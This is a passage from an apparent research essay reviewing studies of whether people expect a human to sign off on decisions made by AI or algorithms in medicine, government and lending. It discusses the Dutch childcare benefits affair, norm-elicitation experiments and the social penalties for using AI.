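Most patients want a doctor to make the final decision, but many are happy for the doctor to use AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviews nine studies that compared a doctor alone, AI alone and a doctor supported by AI, and most patients preferred a doctor supported by AI. In focus groups described in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three participants would have chosen a radiology practice that uses AI to investigate a suspected serious disease, as long as the doctors remained responsible for the diagnosis.

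Experiments give a less favourable picture of doctors using AI. In a study by Chen and Cui, 1,762 American adults read a description of a doctor and trusted the doctor less if it mentioned AI assistance than if it did not mention AI, according to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that other vignette experiments found no such loss of trust.

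These results don't necessarily conflict. People who compare three arrangements side by side can see that AI adds something to the doctor's judgement, while people who read about only one doctor may wonder why she needs the help, as the clinicians at Johns Hopkins perhaps did. But none of these studies measured what doctors thought patients wanted.

### Who signs a public decision

When someone claims a benefit, an agency's software typically checks the application and calculates the payment or estimates the risk of error or fraud. A caseworker examines the claims the software flags. The agency then sends its decision, and the claimant can object and eventually go to court. The caseworker's reference network probably consists of her team and her superiors. Courts, politicians and the press also matter, but she may learn what they want mainly through her superiors. Claimants have the most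 at stake but probably influence her less than any of these groups.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, reported in 2019 that Polish job advisers had changed fewer than one in a hundred of the algorithm's classifications. Their managers sometimes discouraged them from making changes.

Judges are more independent. In some criminal courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but the judge decides on bail or the sentence and may have to give reasons. Her reference network probably includes other judges and the higher courts, and may include the press and, if she is elected, voters. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, cites research showing that judges often stop using such tools because they don't trust them. A judge who overrules software may face less resistance than a caseworker who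 does so, since everyone regards the decision as hers.

### Does a human in the loop make public decisions more acceptable?

Several experiments suggest that people accept AI in decision-making more readily when humans are also involved. Naomi Aoki (2021), in *The Importance of the Assurance That "Humans Are Still in the Decision Loop"*, asked people in Japan about AI that draws up nursing care plans, and found that they trusted it more when told that humans would still be involved in the decisions. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, gave 572 people one of three descriptions of how the EU makes policy. Participants considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on both process and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a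 say.

In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked people to judge short descriptions of public decisions that varied in the type of decision, the data, the oversight and the errors. Human involvement made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system made significant errors. The effect was largest for decisions with serious consequences, such as parole.

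What people want from the human may depend on what they think the machine lacks. Schenk asked 793 students in Switzerland whether criminal courts should be allowed to let AI decide cases. Two ideals affected their answers: mechanical objectivity (applying the same rules to everyone without personal judgement) and empathic understanding (the ability to share what another person feels and wants). Students who cared more about contact and solidarity with others were especially sceptical of AI because it lacks empathy.

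Schenk didn't test a court in which a judge approves the AI's decision. If people object to AI because it has no empathy, a judge could meet that objection by hearing the defendant before approving the sentence, but not by only signing it. People who value consistency might prefer that the judge not change the AI's decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that American participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and made decisions that were easier to understand, so part of what people want from a judge may be a fair procedure that doesn't strictly need a human.

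All these experiments measure the views of citizens or students. A caseworker may know nothing about the results, and a superior who knows them may conclude that the public wants a signature. In most of the experiments, participants learn that a human takes part but not how carefully she checks, so the results can't show whether people would still approve if they knew that she agreed with the machine nearly every time.

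### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks this approval is a problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and rely on it sometimes too much and sometimes too little. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore fails to help and also does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and software companies shift responsibility to the caseworkers who use it.

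Waldman and Martin's results support part of this argument, because their participants gave credit for human involvement even when it hadn't prevented serious errors. Courts may give similar credit. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The court required warnings about the scores' limits and relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the scores. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, that freedom protects defendants less than the court supposed.

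Defenders of human oversight can reply that officials don't always defer to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But this doesn't show that they could recognise a bad prediction. The HR and banking professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also often departed from the AI's advice, and most of them lost money by doing so.

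Another reply is that reviewers fail for reasons an agency can fix. The agency can explain the machine's recommendations, give reviewers more time, stop rewarding them for speed and have other staff audit their decisions. Green could accept this, but only if the agency first shows that these changes work. Under Green's proposal, an agency must justify both the algorithm and the planned oversight with evidence, and the public must review and approve them before the agency can use the system. The disagreement is therefore partly over whether an agency must show that oversight works before it uses a system, or can improve the oversight while using it, as supporters of current policies would allow.

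People may also value human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. A claimant may want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it, even if that person rarely changes anything. This is a good reason to give the caseworker real authority, but not to have her sign decisions she doesn't understand, because she can't explain them and may only take the blame.

Green's argument could also explain why an official's superiors might accept her signature alone. If citizens approve of a signed decision whether or not she read the file, asking her to read it only adds work.

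### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters and ordered many to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a model gave applications a risk score from 2013, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials received no explanation for the high scores.

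An official could therefore check a family's documents and clear them if she found nothing wrong, but she couldn't check why the model had flagged them. The model still determined which families had to prove their innocence, partly by nationality. Checking the flagged families more closely would also uncover more of their mistakes, which could make the model seem accurate.

Careful reading might not have helped much anyway, because sign-off can only prevent mistakes that the signer has the power to correct. If parents had failed to pay or document a small part of their childcare costs, the authority interpreted the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. An official who found a minor mistake and demanded everything back would have been applying the rule correctly, as her superiors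 and the courts understood it.

The model was only partly responsible for the affair. An anti-fraud team also investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to large groups of their clients without examining each family properly. People made those decisions, so replacing the model with more officials wouldn't have been enough to prevent the affair.

Officials knew that others wanted them to be tough on fraud rather than to review cases independently. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs who had claimed Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. A caseworker's normative expectations at that time may well have been that her superiors, parliament and the press thought she should be strict. Some people inside the authority disagreed. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, warned in a memo that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and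 should compensate them. Managers didn't act on her advice. We don't know how many caseworkers privately agreed with her, or whether each of them thought the others approved of the policy.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which held the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts responsible. The government resigned the following month.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their experiment with civil servants soon afterwards. In an earlier experiment, members of the public had been more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants showed no such pattern, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more aware of discrimination. If so, public condemnation can change how officials treat a recommendation. But civil servants may differ from the public for other reasons, such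 as training, and the researchers have no results from civil servants before the scandal.

### What we know about each belief

The evidence has much the same gaps as in hiring and lending.

| | Medicine | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Partly known. Utah has published how often reviewing physicians agreed with the AI, but only for a small pilot. | Partly known. There are documented failures in the Netherlands, Australia and Poland, but few override rates. |
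| Personal normative beliefs | Most patients want a doctor to decide. Professional bodies agree, but the AMA's survey didn't ask individual doctors about sign-off. | Citizens find automated decisions more acceptable if a person is involved. There is little on officials' own views. |
| Empirical expectations | Empty | Empty |
| Normative expectations | Almost empty. Doctors can read what professional bodies want, and Yang and colleagues measured how clinicians rate one another, but not what they expect. | Empty for sign-off. The Dutch affair suggests that officials felt pressure to be strict, not to review independently. |

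A social norm of sign-off is more likely in medicine than in government. Medical professional bodies publicly support human decisions, and clinicians think less of colleagues who rely on AI. But doctors could sign even without a norm, because of their licences, their legal liability or their beliefs about safety. In government, the clearest evidence is of pressure on officials to work quickly in Australia, to leave classifications unchanged in Poland and to be strict in the Netherlands. An official could have met each of these demands by signing the system's output.

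## What do people think others approve of when a machine decides?

Surveys show that many job seekers, patients and citizens want a person to decide. But a loan officer's normative expectations depend on what she thinks her colleagues believe, and people are often wrong about each other's views. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared people's views in 11 countries with their guesses about how many others shared them. In seven countries, people underestimated how many others thought humans were the main cause of climate change, with the largest gap in Brazil, at 12 percentage points. In the other four they overestimated it, with the largest gap in China, at 17 points. Because the errors go in both directions, a researcher who wants to know what officers think their colleagues approve of has to ask the officers, since she can't work it out by surveying the colleagues.

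### How the Krupka-Weber task works

People who are asked what others think may not try hard, or may give their own opinion instead. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber addressed this in 2013 with the method that Lane and colleagues later used to study legal thresholds. In a Krupka-Weber task, participants rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate, and earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. The researchers score the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then average them.

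Suppose an officer privately thinks it is "somewhat appropriate" to let the credit model refuse a loan on its own. She thinks there is a 60% chance that her colleagues' most common rating is "very inappropriate", and a 20% chance that it is the same as hers. If she earns €10 for matching their most common rating, she can expect €6 on average from answering "very inappropriate" and €2 from giving her own opinion, so she has a reason to set her opinion aside.

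Participants could all earn the bonus by choosing the same absurd answer, but they can't talk to one another, so the safest choice is the judgement they think everyone shares. Because they report what they think others believe, the task can't detect pluralistic ignorance. If officers all wrongly believe that their colleagues value sign-off, they will all rate an unsigned loan "very inappropriate" and collect the bonus. A researcher would also have to ask the officers for their own opinions to discover the mistake.

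The task also doesn't measure empirical expectations, because people can agree that something is appropriate without believing that anyone does it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, asked about both kinds of expectation. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one computer program, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by half before the group shared it equally.

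Afterwards, participants rated contributions of 75 and 100 tokens as the most appropriate. But their median guess about what others had contributed was 41 tokens, which was almost exactly right. Their median guess about what others thought they *should* contribute was only 46. Similarly, officers at a bank might rate careful review as very appropriate even if everyone there knows nobody does it. Calling the program an AI made no significant difference to these answers, perhaps because players saw only the group's total and couldn't tell what the AI had contributed.

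### When a language model divides the money

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the Krupka-Weber task to test whether people judge a decision differently when a language model makes it on someone's behalf. They recruited 2,658 participants in representative samples from the UK and the US.

The 1,153 British participants considered the Dictator Game, in which one player divides £10 with another, who has to accept the result. Half rated divisions chosen by a person, and the other half rated the same divisions when the person had left the choice to a language model. Each participant rated all 11 possible whole-pound divisions. They could earn 50p by matching their own group's most common answer for a division chosen at random.

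The 1,505 American participants considered the Ultimatum Game, in which the second player can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. They rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. For one group, both players were people; for another, a model made the offer; and for a third, a model decided whether to accept it.

The table shows how average ratings changed when a model replaced a person. An asterisk marks differences that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

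| Amount for the second player, out of 10 | Dividing the money: a model divides | Rejecting the offer: a model rejects a person's offer | Rejecting the offer: a person rejects a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100* | −0.106 | −0.086 |
| 1 | −0.131* | −0.081 | −0.072 |
| 2 | −0.171* | −0.088 | −0.036 |
| 3 | −0.182* | −0.060 | +0.013 |
| 4 | −0.209* | +0.015 | +0.082 |
| 5 | −0.196* | +0.055 | +0.064 |
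| 6 | −0.124* | +0.047 | +0.118* |
| 7 | −0.101* | +0.009 | +0.119* |
| 8 | −0.063 | +0.019 | +0.150* |
| 9 | −0.045 | +0.004 | +0.168* |
| 10 | +0.074 | −0.008 | +0.169* |

(One of the paper's tables gives the first figure as −0.010, but this is a misprint. The confidence interval beside it runs from −0.152 to −0.049, and another table gives the size of the difference as 0.100.)

In the Dictator Game, participants rated the equal split highest on average, whether a person or a model chose it. But they rated eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model chose them than when a person did. Worry that a model would be stingy therefore doesn't fully explain the lower ratings, and some participants may have objected to leaving the decision to a model at all.

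The difference was larger for divisions that favoured the person who had delegated the choice. If we pick one rating at random from each group, the rating for the model is more likely to be lower than higher, by 16 percentage points for these divisions and 5 points for generous ones. Even the largest difference in average ratings, 0.209, is less than a third of a step on the scale. Lane and colleagues found much larger falls at some legal thresholds.

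In the Ultimatum Game, participants didn't rate a model's rejections as significantly less appropriate than a person's, although the researchers had predicted they would. Ratings were slightly lower for the model when the offer was 3 or less, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of this size.

When a model made the offer, participants thought it more appropriate to reject offers of more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people consider such offers unfair to the person the model works for. But rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 costs that person the remaining 2, so a wish to protect them doesn't easily explain this view.

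The researchers define the social norm as the action people rate as most appropriate. In Bicchieri's theory, this would be only part of a social norm, because it leaves out empirical expectations and conditional preferences.

### Is a loan decision like dividing ten pounds?

In the Dictator Game, as in lending, one side decides and the other has to live with the result. But the first player keeps whatever the second doesn't get, whereas a loan officer doesn't keep the money she refuses to lend. Dividing £10 also takes no expertise, while a credit model may predict repayment better than the officer can. People might accept a machine's decision more readily if it is more accurate, or less readily if someone's job or home depends on it.

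More importantly, no person signs off on the model's choice in the Dictator Game. The experiment compares a model deciding alone with a person deciding alone, so we can't tell whether people would object less if a person had confirmed the model's choice.

The Ultimatum Game is closer to sign-off when a model makes the offer and a person can reject it. Participants didn't judge rejecting a model's offer to be significantly less appropriate than rejecting a person's, whatever the amount. If bank staff think the same way, an officer has little reason to fear disapproval just for overruling a machine. However, a player who rejects an offer gives up her own money, while the officer decides for the bank and her decision affects an applicant.

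The two games suggest that people may mind a machine allocating money more than enforcing fairness. A bank might then face less disapproval if a model checked its officers' decisions than if the model made them, even if the model could block a loan either way. A norm of sign-off might cover only the loans that the model decides. But it isn't clear how people would classify a refusal, because the bank is allocating money but could also say that it is enforcing its lending criteria. The contrast also comes from different games in different countries, so something other than the machine's role could explain it.

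### The social penalty for relying on AI

An officer who signs off on a model's decisions relies on AI at work, and others may think less of her for it. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied both the penalty workers expect and the penalty observers impose.

*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments. To measure the penalty people expect, the researchers asked 497 people to imagine using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell others which tool they had used.

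To measure the penalty that people actually impose, the researchers had 1,215 participants read about employees who received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the others, regardless of the employees' age, gender or occupation. Workers are therefore right to expect a penalty, but we can't tell whether they overestimate or underestimate it, because the two experiments compared AI with different alternatives.

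The penalty also depends on the observer and the task. In a hiring experiment, 1,718 participants chose between candidates, knowing their pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer daily users. In another experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI. If an officer's colleagues all use the credit model and think it works well, they may not think less of her for relying on it.

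However, widespread use may not remove the penalty. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of American knowledge workers use AI at work. Yet in the software company's experiment with nearly 1,000 of them, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI to write it. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports a similar penalty from the public for doctors who say they use AI.

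Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, told 491 British participants about people who had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in pictures, some with a language model's help. Each participant had 40p, and every penny they spent destroyed 5p of another person's bonus. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used the model for every picture. Everyone who received the bonus had a perfect score, so participants weren't punishing mistakes. People in such games sometimes destroy money for no clear reason, but here participants destroyed more of a person's bonus the more that person had used the model.

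Participants also punished people more heavily if they *said* they had never used the model than if the researchers had observed them not using it, apparently because participants doubted the claim. An officer who signs a decision makes a similar claim, that she has considered the case herself. If her colleagues suspect that she doesn't read the files, they may give her little credit for signing them.

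These judgements, like the clinicians' ratings of their colleagues, are mostly about ability, effort or who deserves a reward. So they don't show whether people would think an officer who let the model decide alone had broken a rule.

### Do people follow a machine less when others can see?

Workers can avoid some of the penalty by following the AI less often. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Almog told them that an HR specialist would evaluate their performance and that the best workers would be invited back at double the pay.

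Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when they knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when they knew the specialist would also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, and they were no better at choosing when to follow the AI. This happened even though the workers knew the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same help. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track record didn't help.

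Almog also let workers choose a trait to highlight in the public feedback on their profile. Workers were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement if the feedback would reveal how much they had relied on AI. They seem to have feared that following the AI made them look unsure of themselves.

Some of the workers later evaluated others and imposed the penalty they themselves had feared. Although their pay depended only on how accurate their partner would be, they treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer.

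The EDPS's checklist includes tracking how often operators override a system. Almog's results suggest that tracking overrides at a bank could change how often they happen. An officer who thinks her manager regards constant agreement as a lack of judgement might overrule the model more often without making better decisions. If her managers discourage overrides, she might overrule it less often.

The freelancers had a financial reason to impress the specialist, so their behaviour may reflect prudence rather than a social norm. But Almog reports that in a companion study, concern about making a good impression reduced reliance on AI even when no money was at stake. The freelancers also started with their own answer, whereas an officer usually sees the model's recommendation first.

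### Do people know what others think of AI?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, measured people's own views of AI but not their guesses about other people's views. They had 589 Americans each rate 12 uses or treatments of AI, from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI make hiring decisions without human review scored 2.73, and using it to decide eligibility for government benefits scored 3.59. 68% of participants thought hiring without review would reduce accountability, though 45% thought it would benefit someone.

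Eriksson and colleagues also asked whether organisations in the participants' country did these things, which comes close to measuring an empirical expectation. But they counted the answers towards a measure of experience with AI. People generally found uses with higher experience scores more acceptable. This may be because people approve of what seems common, or because organisations adopt what people already approve of.

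*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) compares people's views of AI in general, rather than of particular decisions, with their guesses about others' views. In a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each, people consistently underestimated how positive others' attitudes to AI were. This made them less willing to adopt AI themselves.

None of these studies is about sign-off, so we don't know whether loan officers make the same mistake about it. If they do, they overestimate how many of their colleagues would object to a loan that no person signed off on. But officers could underestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for AI and still be right about what those colleagues think of sign-off, because people can like AI and still want a person to approve its decisions.

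### Public statements as signals of approval

People can also infer what others approve of from what public figures say. In November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for humans to keep control of AI. A loan officer might infer from this, as she might from a law, that most voters and colleagues agree, since politicians usually try to avoid unpopular positions. Her normative expectations could then strengthen even if the statement didn't change anyone's own view.

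A statement like this is probably a weaker signal than a law, because it is easier to make and nobody has to act on it. It is also so vague that a bank that only monitors its automated loans could say that humans are in control.

The call could even weaken the officer's empirical expectations. If a prime minister has to urge people to keep control of AI, the officer may infer that some organisations are already giving it up. She would then be more confident that others think a person should decide, but less confident that people still make these decisions in practice.

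## Do choices change when expectations change?

Suppose a survey found that the loan officers who expect their colleagues to review files are also the ones who review files themselves. Their expectations might lead them to review. But reviewing might instead lead them to expect it of others, because people tend to assume that others would act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Or a strict branch manager might make everyone review files and talk about reviewing, causing both the conduct and the expectation. In the last two cases, changing an officer's expectation would not change whether the officer reviews files.

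Bicchieri and colleagues describe an Ultimatum Game experiment in which the first player could keep $5 of $10, keep $8, or toss a coin to decide between the two. First players were more likely to toss the coin if they expected more of the second players to call it fair. This normative expectation may have influenced their choice, but some may have wanted the extra money first, then convinced themselves that second players would call the toss fair. The toss paid the first player $6.50 on average, compared with $5 for an even split, and first players thought 79% of second players would call it fair when only 52% did.

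To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to change people's expectations herself and see whether their choices change too. If she decides at random whose expectations to change, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how strict their managers are.

### What other players did and what they thought right

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, used this method with the Dictator Game. A "divider" had $10 to share with a receiver. Before choosing, dividers read one or two messages about people who had played the game the year before:

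| | What past dividers did | What past dividers said |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 60% shared about equally, keeping $5 or $6 | 60% said dividers should share about equally |
| Selfish | 60% kept $8 or $9 | 60% said dividers should keep $8 or $9 |

All four messages were true. Results had varied across past sessions, so the researchers could change expectations by choosing which session to mention. Some dividers read two conflicting messages, either that most people had shared fairly but recommended selfishness, or that most had been selfish but recommended fairness.

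The researchers also asked dividers what they expected others to do and what they expected others to consider right, and rewarded accurate guesses. The messages strongly changed these expectations, and choices changed too. For example, a divider who expected 50% of others to share fairly was about 6% more likely to do so than one who expected 45%.

In the best-known result, which concerns the conflicting messages, Bicchieri and Xiao found that dividers' beliefs about what others did predicted their choices. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, beliefs about what others thought right had no significant further effect.

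This result is weaker than it sounds. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, point out that the share of dividers who split the money fairly didn't differ between the two conflicting pairs of messages. If other people's conduct mattered more than their opinions, dividers who read that others had been fair should have split the money fairly more often. The finding comes instead from comparing the expectations dividers reported, which the researchers had influenced but not assigned. This raises the same problem as the survey of loan officers, since a divider who meant to keep $9 might have told herself that others would too.

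Bicchieri's own theory could also explain the tie. Someone who follows a social norm needs both empirical and normative expectations, and each conflicting pair of messages undermined one of them. Sharing should therefore have fallen in both groups, perhaps by the same amount. On this reading, normative expectations did matter. If they had made no difference, sharing in this game would look more like a descriptive norm than a social norm. A group that read no message would have helped show whether the conflicting messages reduced sharing at all, but the experiment didn't include one.

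### Does other people's conduct always matter more?

Raihani and McAuliffe ran their own Dictator Game with 1,200 American online workers, who each had $1 to share. Some read that most players gave at least a certain amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read a suggestion that they give one of these amounts. Control groups read an irrelevant fact about the age of online workers. The suggestions made people more likely to give at least the amount mentioned, while the information about what most players gave did not.

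The two experiments tested different things, which may be why this result seems to contradict the 2009 study. In the later experiment, nobody had to choose between what others did and what others thought was right. The suggestion also wasn't attributed to anyone, so players may have taken it as the researchers' wish rather than their peers' opinion. Players knew that the receiver would also see the suggestion, which may have made it harder to ignore. Between 38% and 48% of people in the control groups gave at least half anyway, so hearing that most players did so may not have surprised anyone or changed expectations much.

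Studies outside the laboratory give some support to the 2009 result. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of research on moral preferences, concludes that people tend to follow empirical expectations when these conflict with normative ones.

The review cites a field experiment by Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) in which people littered more in places that already had litter. Raihani and McAuliffe describe another study, in which visitors to an American forest stole more petrified wood when a sign mentioned that many past visitors had taken some, even though other signs prohibited it.

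Signs of approval or disapproval can offset this effect. Cialdini and colleagues also had an actor drop litter in front of passers-by. People were less likely to copy the actor if someone had swept the existing litter into a pile, which showed both that many people littered and that somebody minded. Similarly, when researchers told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours', those who used less than average began to use more, unless the message included a smiling face to show approval.

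People's own convictions may also limit how much others influence them. *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms on the trade-off* (2020) describes an experiment by Capraro and Rand (2018) in which players chose between an equal division and one with a larger total. Telling players that others had chosen differently had very little effect, because most did what they personally thought was right. A loan officer who believes that applicants deserve a human decision might be just as hard to influence.

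In all these experiments, it's hard to change one expectation without changing the other. According to *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games*, people tend to infer what others approve of from what is common. Suppose an officer heard that most banks had dropped sign-off and inferred that others approved of dropping it. If her conduct then changed, this would show that expectations matter, but not which one. The researcher would have to measure both expectations afterwards, as Bicchieri and Xiao did.

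### Do people dislike AI or just unusual choices?

Experiments on decisions about AI have mostly varied what is usual, not what others approve of. Many earlier studies found algorithm aversion, a tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Bogard and Shu (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion and the Aversion to Counter-Normative Decision Procedures*, suspected that these studies had mixed up dislike of algorithms with dislike of unusual procedures. The studies mostly concerned decisions that people usually make, so anyone who chose the algorithm was also choosing the unusual option.

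In their first experiment, 1,168 Americans read about a patient called Smith, who could have either a doctor or an algorithm analyse a blood sample. Some participants read that doctors nearly always did this kind of analysis, and others that algorithms did. Smith picked one, and it missed a blood disorder. Participants then rated how much Smith would regret the choice, from 0 to 6.

When doctors were the usual choice, participants expected 1.72 points more regret if Smith had chosen the algorithm. When algorithms were the usual choice, participants expected 0.55 points less. On average, choosing the algorithm added about 0.58 points, which is half the difference between those two figures. Making the unusual choice added about 1.14 points, which is half their sum and about twice the effect of choosing the algorithm.

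In another of their experiments, which involved a real choice, 911 participants saw the same ten forecasts of baseball players' performance, but some were told they came from a talent scout and others from an algorithm. Participants then read that professional teams mostly relied on scouts, or mostly on algorithms, and chose which of the two would determine their bonus. They were more likely to abandon the forecaster they had seen if they had read that teams mostly relied on the other kind. They may have wanted to fit in, but they may also have reasoned that professional teams know which method works. The second motive would rest on a factual belief, like that of a lender who copies other lenders because they probably know better.

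Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different*, adapted the first experiment to office work. Their 245 British participants imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee sees either that others usually ask a senior analyst for help or that they usually use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The employee then does one or the other, and the client dislikes the analysis.

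The researchers varied three things: what was usual, whether the employee followed it, and whether the people setting the example were colleagues or a superior. This is a 2×2×2 design, with eight versions of the story. Participants rated their regret as the employee on a five-point scale, with these average results:

| What the employee did | Following or ignoring colleagues | Following or ignoring a superior |
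|---|---|---|
| Used AI when others asked an analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Used AI, as others did | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Asked an analyst when others used AI | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Asked an analyst, as others did | 3.13 | 3.28 |

Using AI raised regret by 0.89 points on average, and going against the norm raised it by 0.25. Using AI added about 0.62 points of regret when AI was the norm, compared with 1.14 when it was not. Whether colleagues or a superior set the example made no significant difference.

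The figures of 0.25 and 0.52 largely describe the same pattern. If going against the norm adds 0.25 points of regret, that regret is added to the AI choice when analysts are the norm and to the analyst choice when AI is the norm. Switching the norm therefore changes the gap in regret between the two choices by about twice 0.25, which is close to 0.52.

The average of 0.25 combines different results for the two choices. In this story, participants who had used AI regretted it more when others asked an analyst than when others used AI, but those who had asked an analyst felt about the same in both cases.

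### Why do the two studies disagree?

Bogard and Shu found that unusual choices caused more regret than algorithms did, while Kornowicz and colleagues found the opposite. The different scales explain little of this difference. Bogard and Shu's 1.14 points convert to 0.76 on the five-point scale, still about three times as large as Kornowicz and colleagues' 0.25.

Kornowicz and colleagues suggest two explanations. They measured regret with five questions, whereas Bogard and Shu used one, and people may regret unusual choices more when the stakes are higher, as in medicine. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with another of Bogard and Shu's experiments, about someone who pays $10 to enter a football betting pool. Losing that bet seems no more serious than failing at one's first assignment in a new job, yet the unusual choice still added 0.76 points of regret on their seven-point scale.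 Choosing an algorithm added no significant regret when each choice was the usual one.

The wording of the stories may matter more. Smith's story described what "nearly always" happens with a blood test, while the new employee only saw what people in one office usually did. Smith's story also gave an accuracy of 99% for the usual analysis and no figure for the alternative. Participants could therefore have thought Smith foolish for giving up a method known to be reliable, rather than for departing from the usual practice.

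In the consulting story, by contrast, participants had reasons unrelated to the norm to regret using AI. Many thought an expert would have produced better work. They also blamed the technology less than they blamed people, so an employee who had used AI had nobody else to blame. A bank that drops sign-off would face a similar problem, because it could no longer point to the officer who approved a bad loan.

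### When people forgive a human mistake

A third study, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), measured what people would do next rather than regret. It gave 594 Americans a story about college admissions in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm had to search a list of 100 former students for 30 who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. Participants then recommended either human officers or algorithms for the whole state. The table shows how many still recommended the kind of decision-maker that had made the mistakes.

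| Usual way of deciding | Still recommended humans after a human's mistakes | Still recommended algorithms after an algorithm's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 55% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 18% | 19% |

Making algorithms the usual choice helped the algorithm only a little, but it made participants much less forgiving of the human. If people judge loan officers the same way, they may tolerate an officer's mistakes mainly because they are used to officers making these decisions. Once most lenders let a model decide, a few wrongful refusals might make people question why a bank still has someone sign off.

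But the story affected more than participants' empirical expectations. It said that about 85% of colleges used the usual method, but also that this college had used it for ten years and that colleges depended on it. Tariq and colleagues note that long use can suggest reliability. Participants might also have worried about the cost of replacing it. These are factual beliefs, and the study can't separate their influence from that of the 85% figure.

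### How close are these experiments to sign-off?

The studies of AI show that information about what is usual can change how people judge a decision, and sometimes what they choose, but none of them tests sign-off directly. In the consulting story, the employee completes and submits the report in every version, so a person always approves the result. The norm is about whom she asks for help. In the blood test and admissions stories, the choice is between a human and an algorithm, and nobody approves the algorithm's output.

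The consulting story also gives participants no choice to make. They read what they have supposedly done, learn that it went badly and report their regret. People may avoid choices they expect to regret, and in one of Bogard and Shu's experiments, participants who expected more regret were more inclined to switch to the other method. But an officer deciding whether to sign doesn't yet know whether the loan will go bad. If most of the model's decisions turn out well, she may give little thought to how she would feel about the exceptions.

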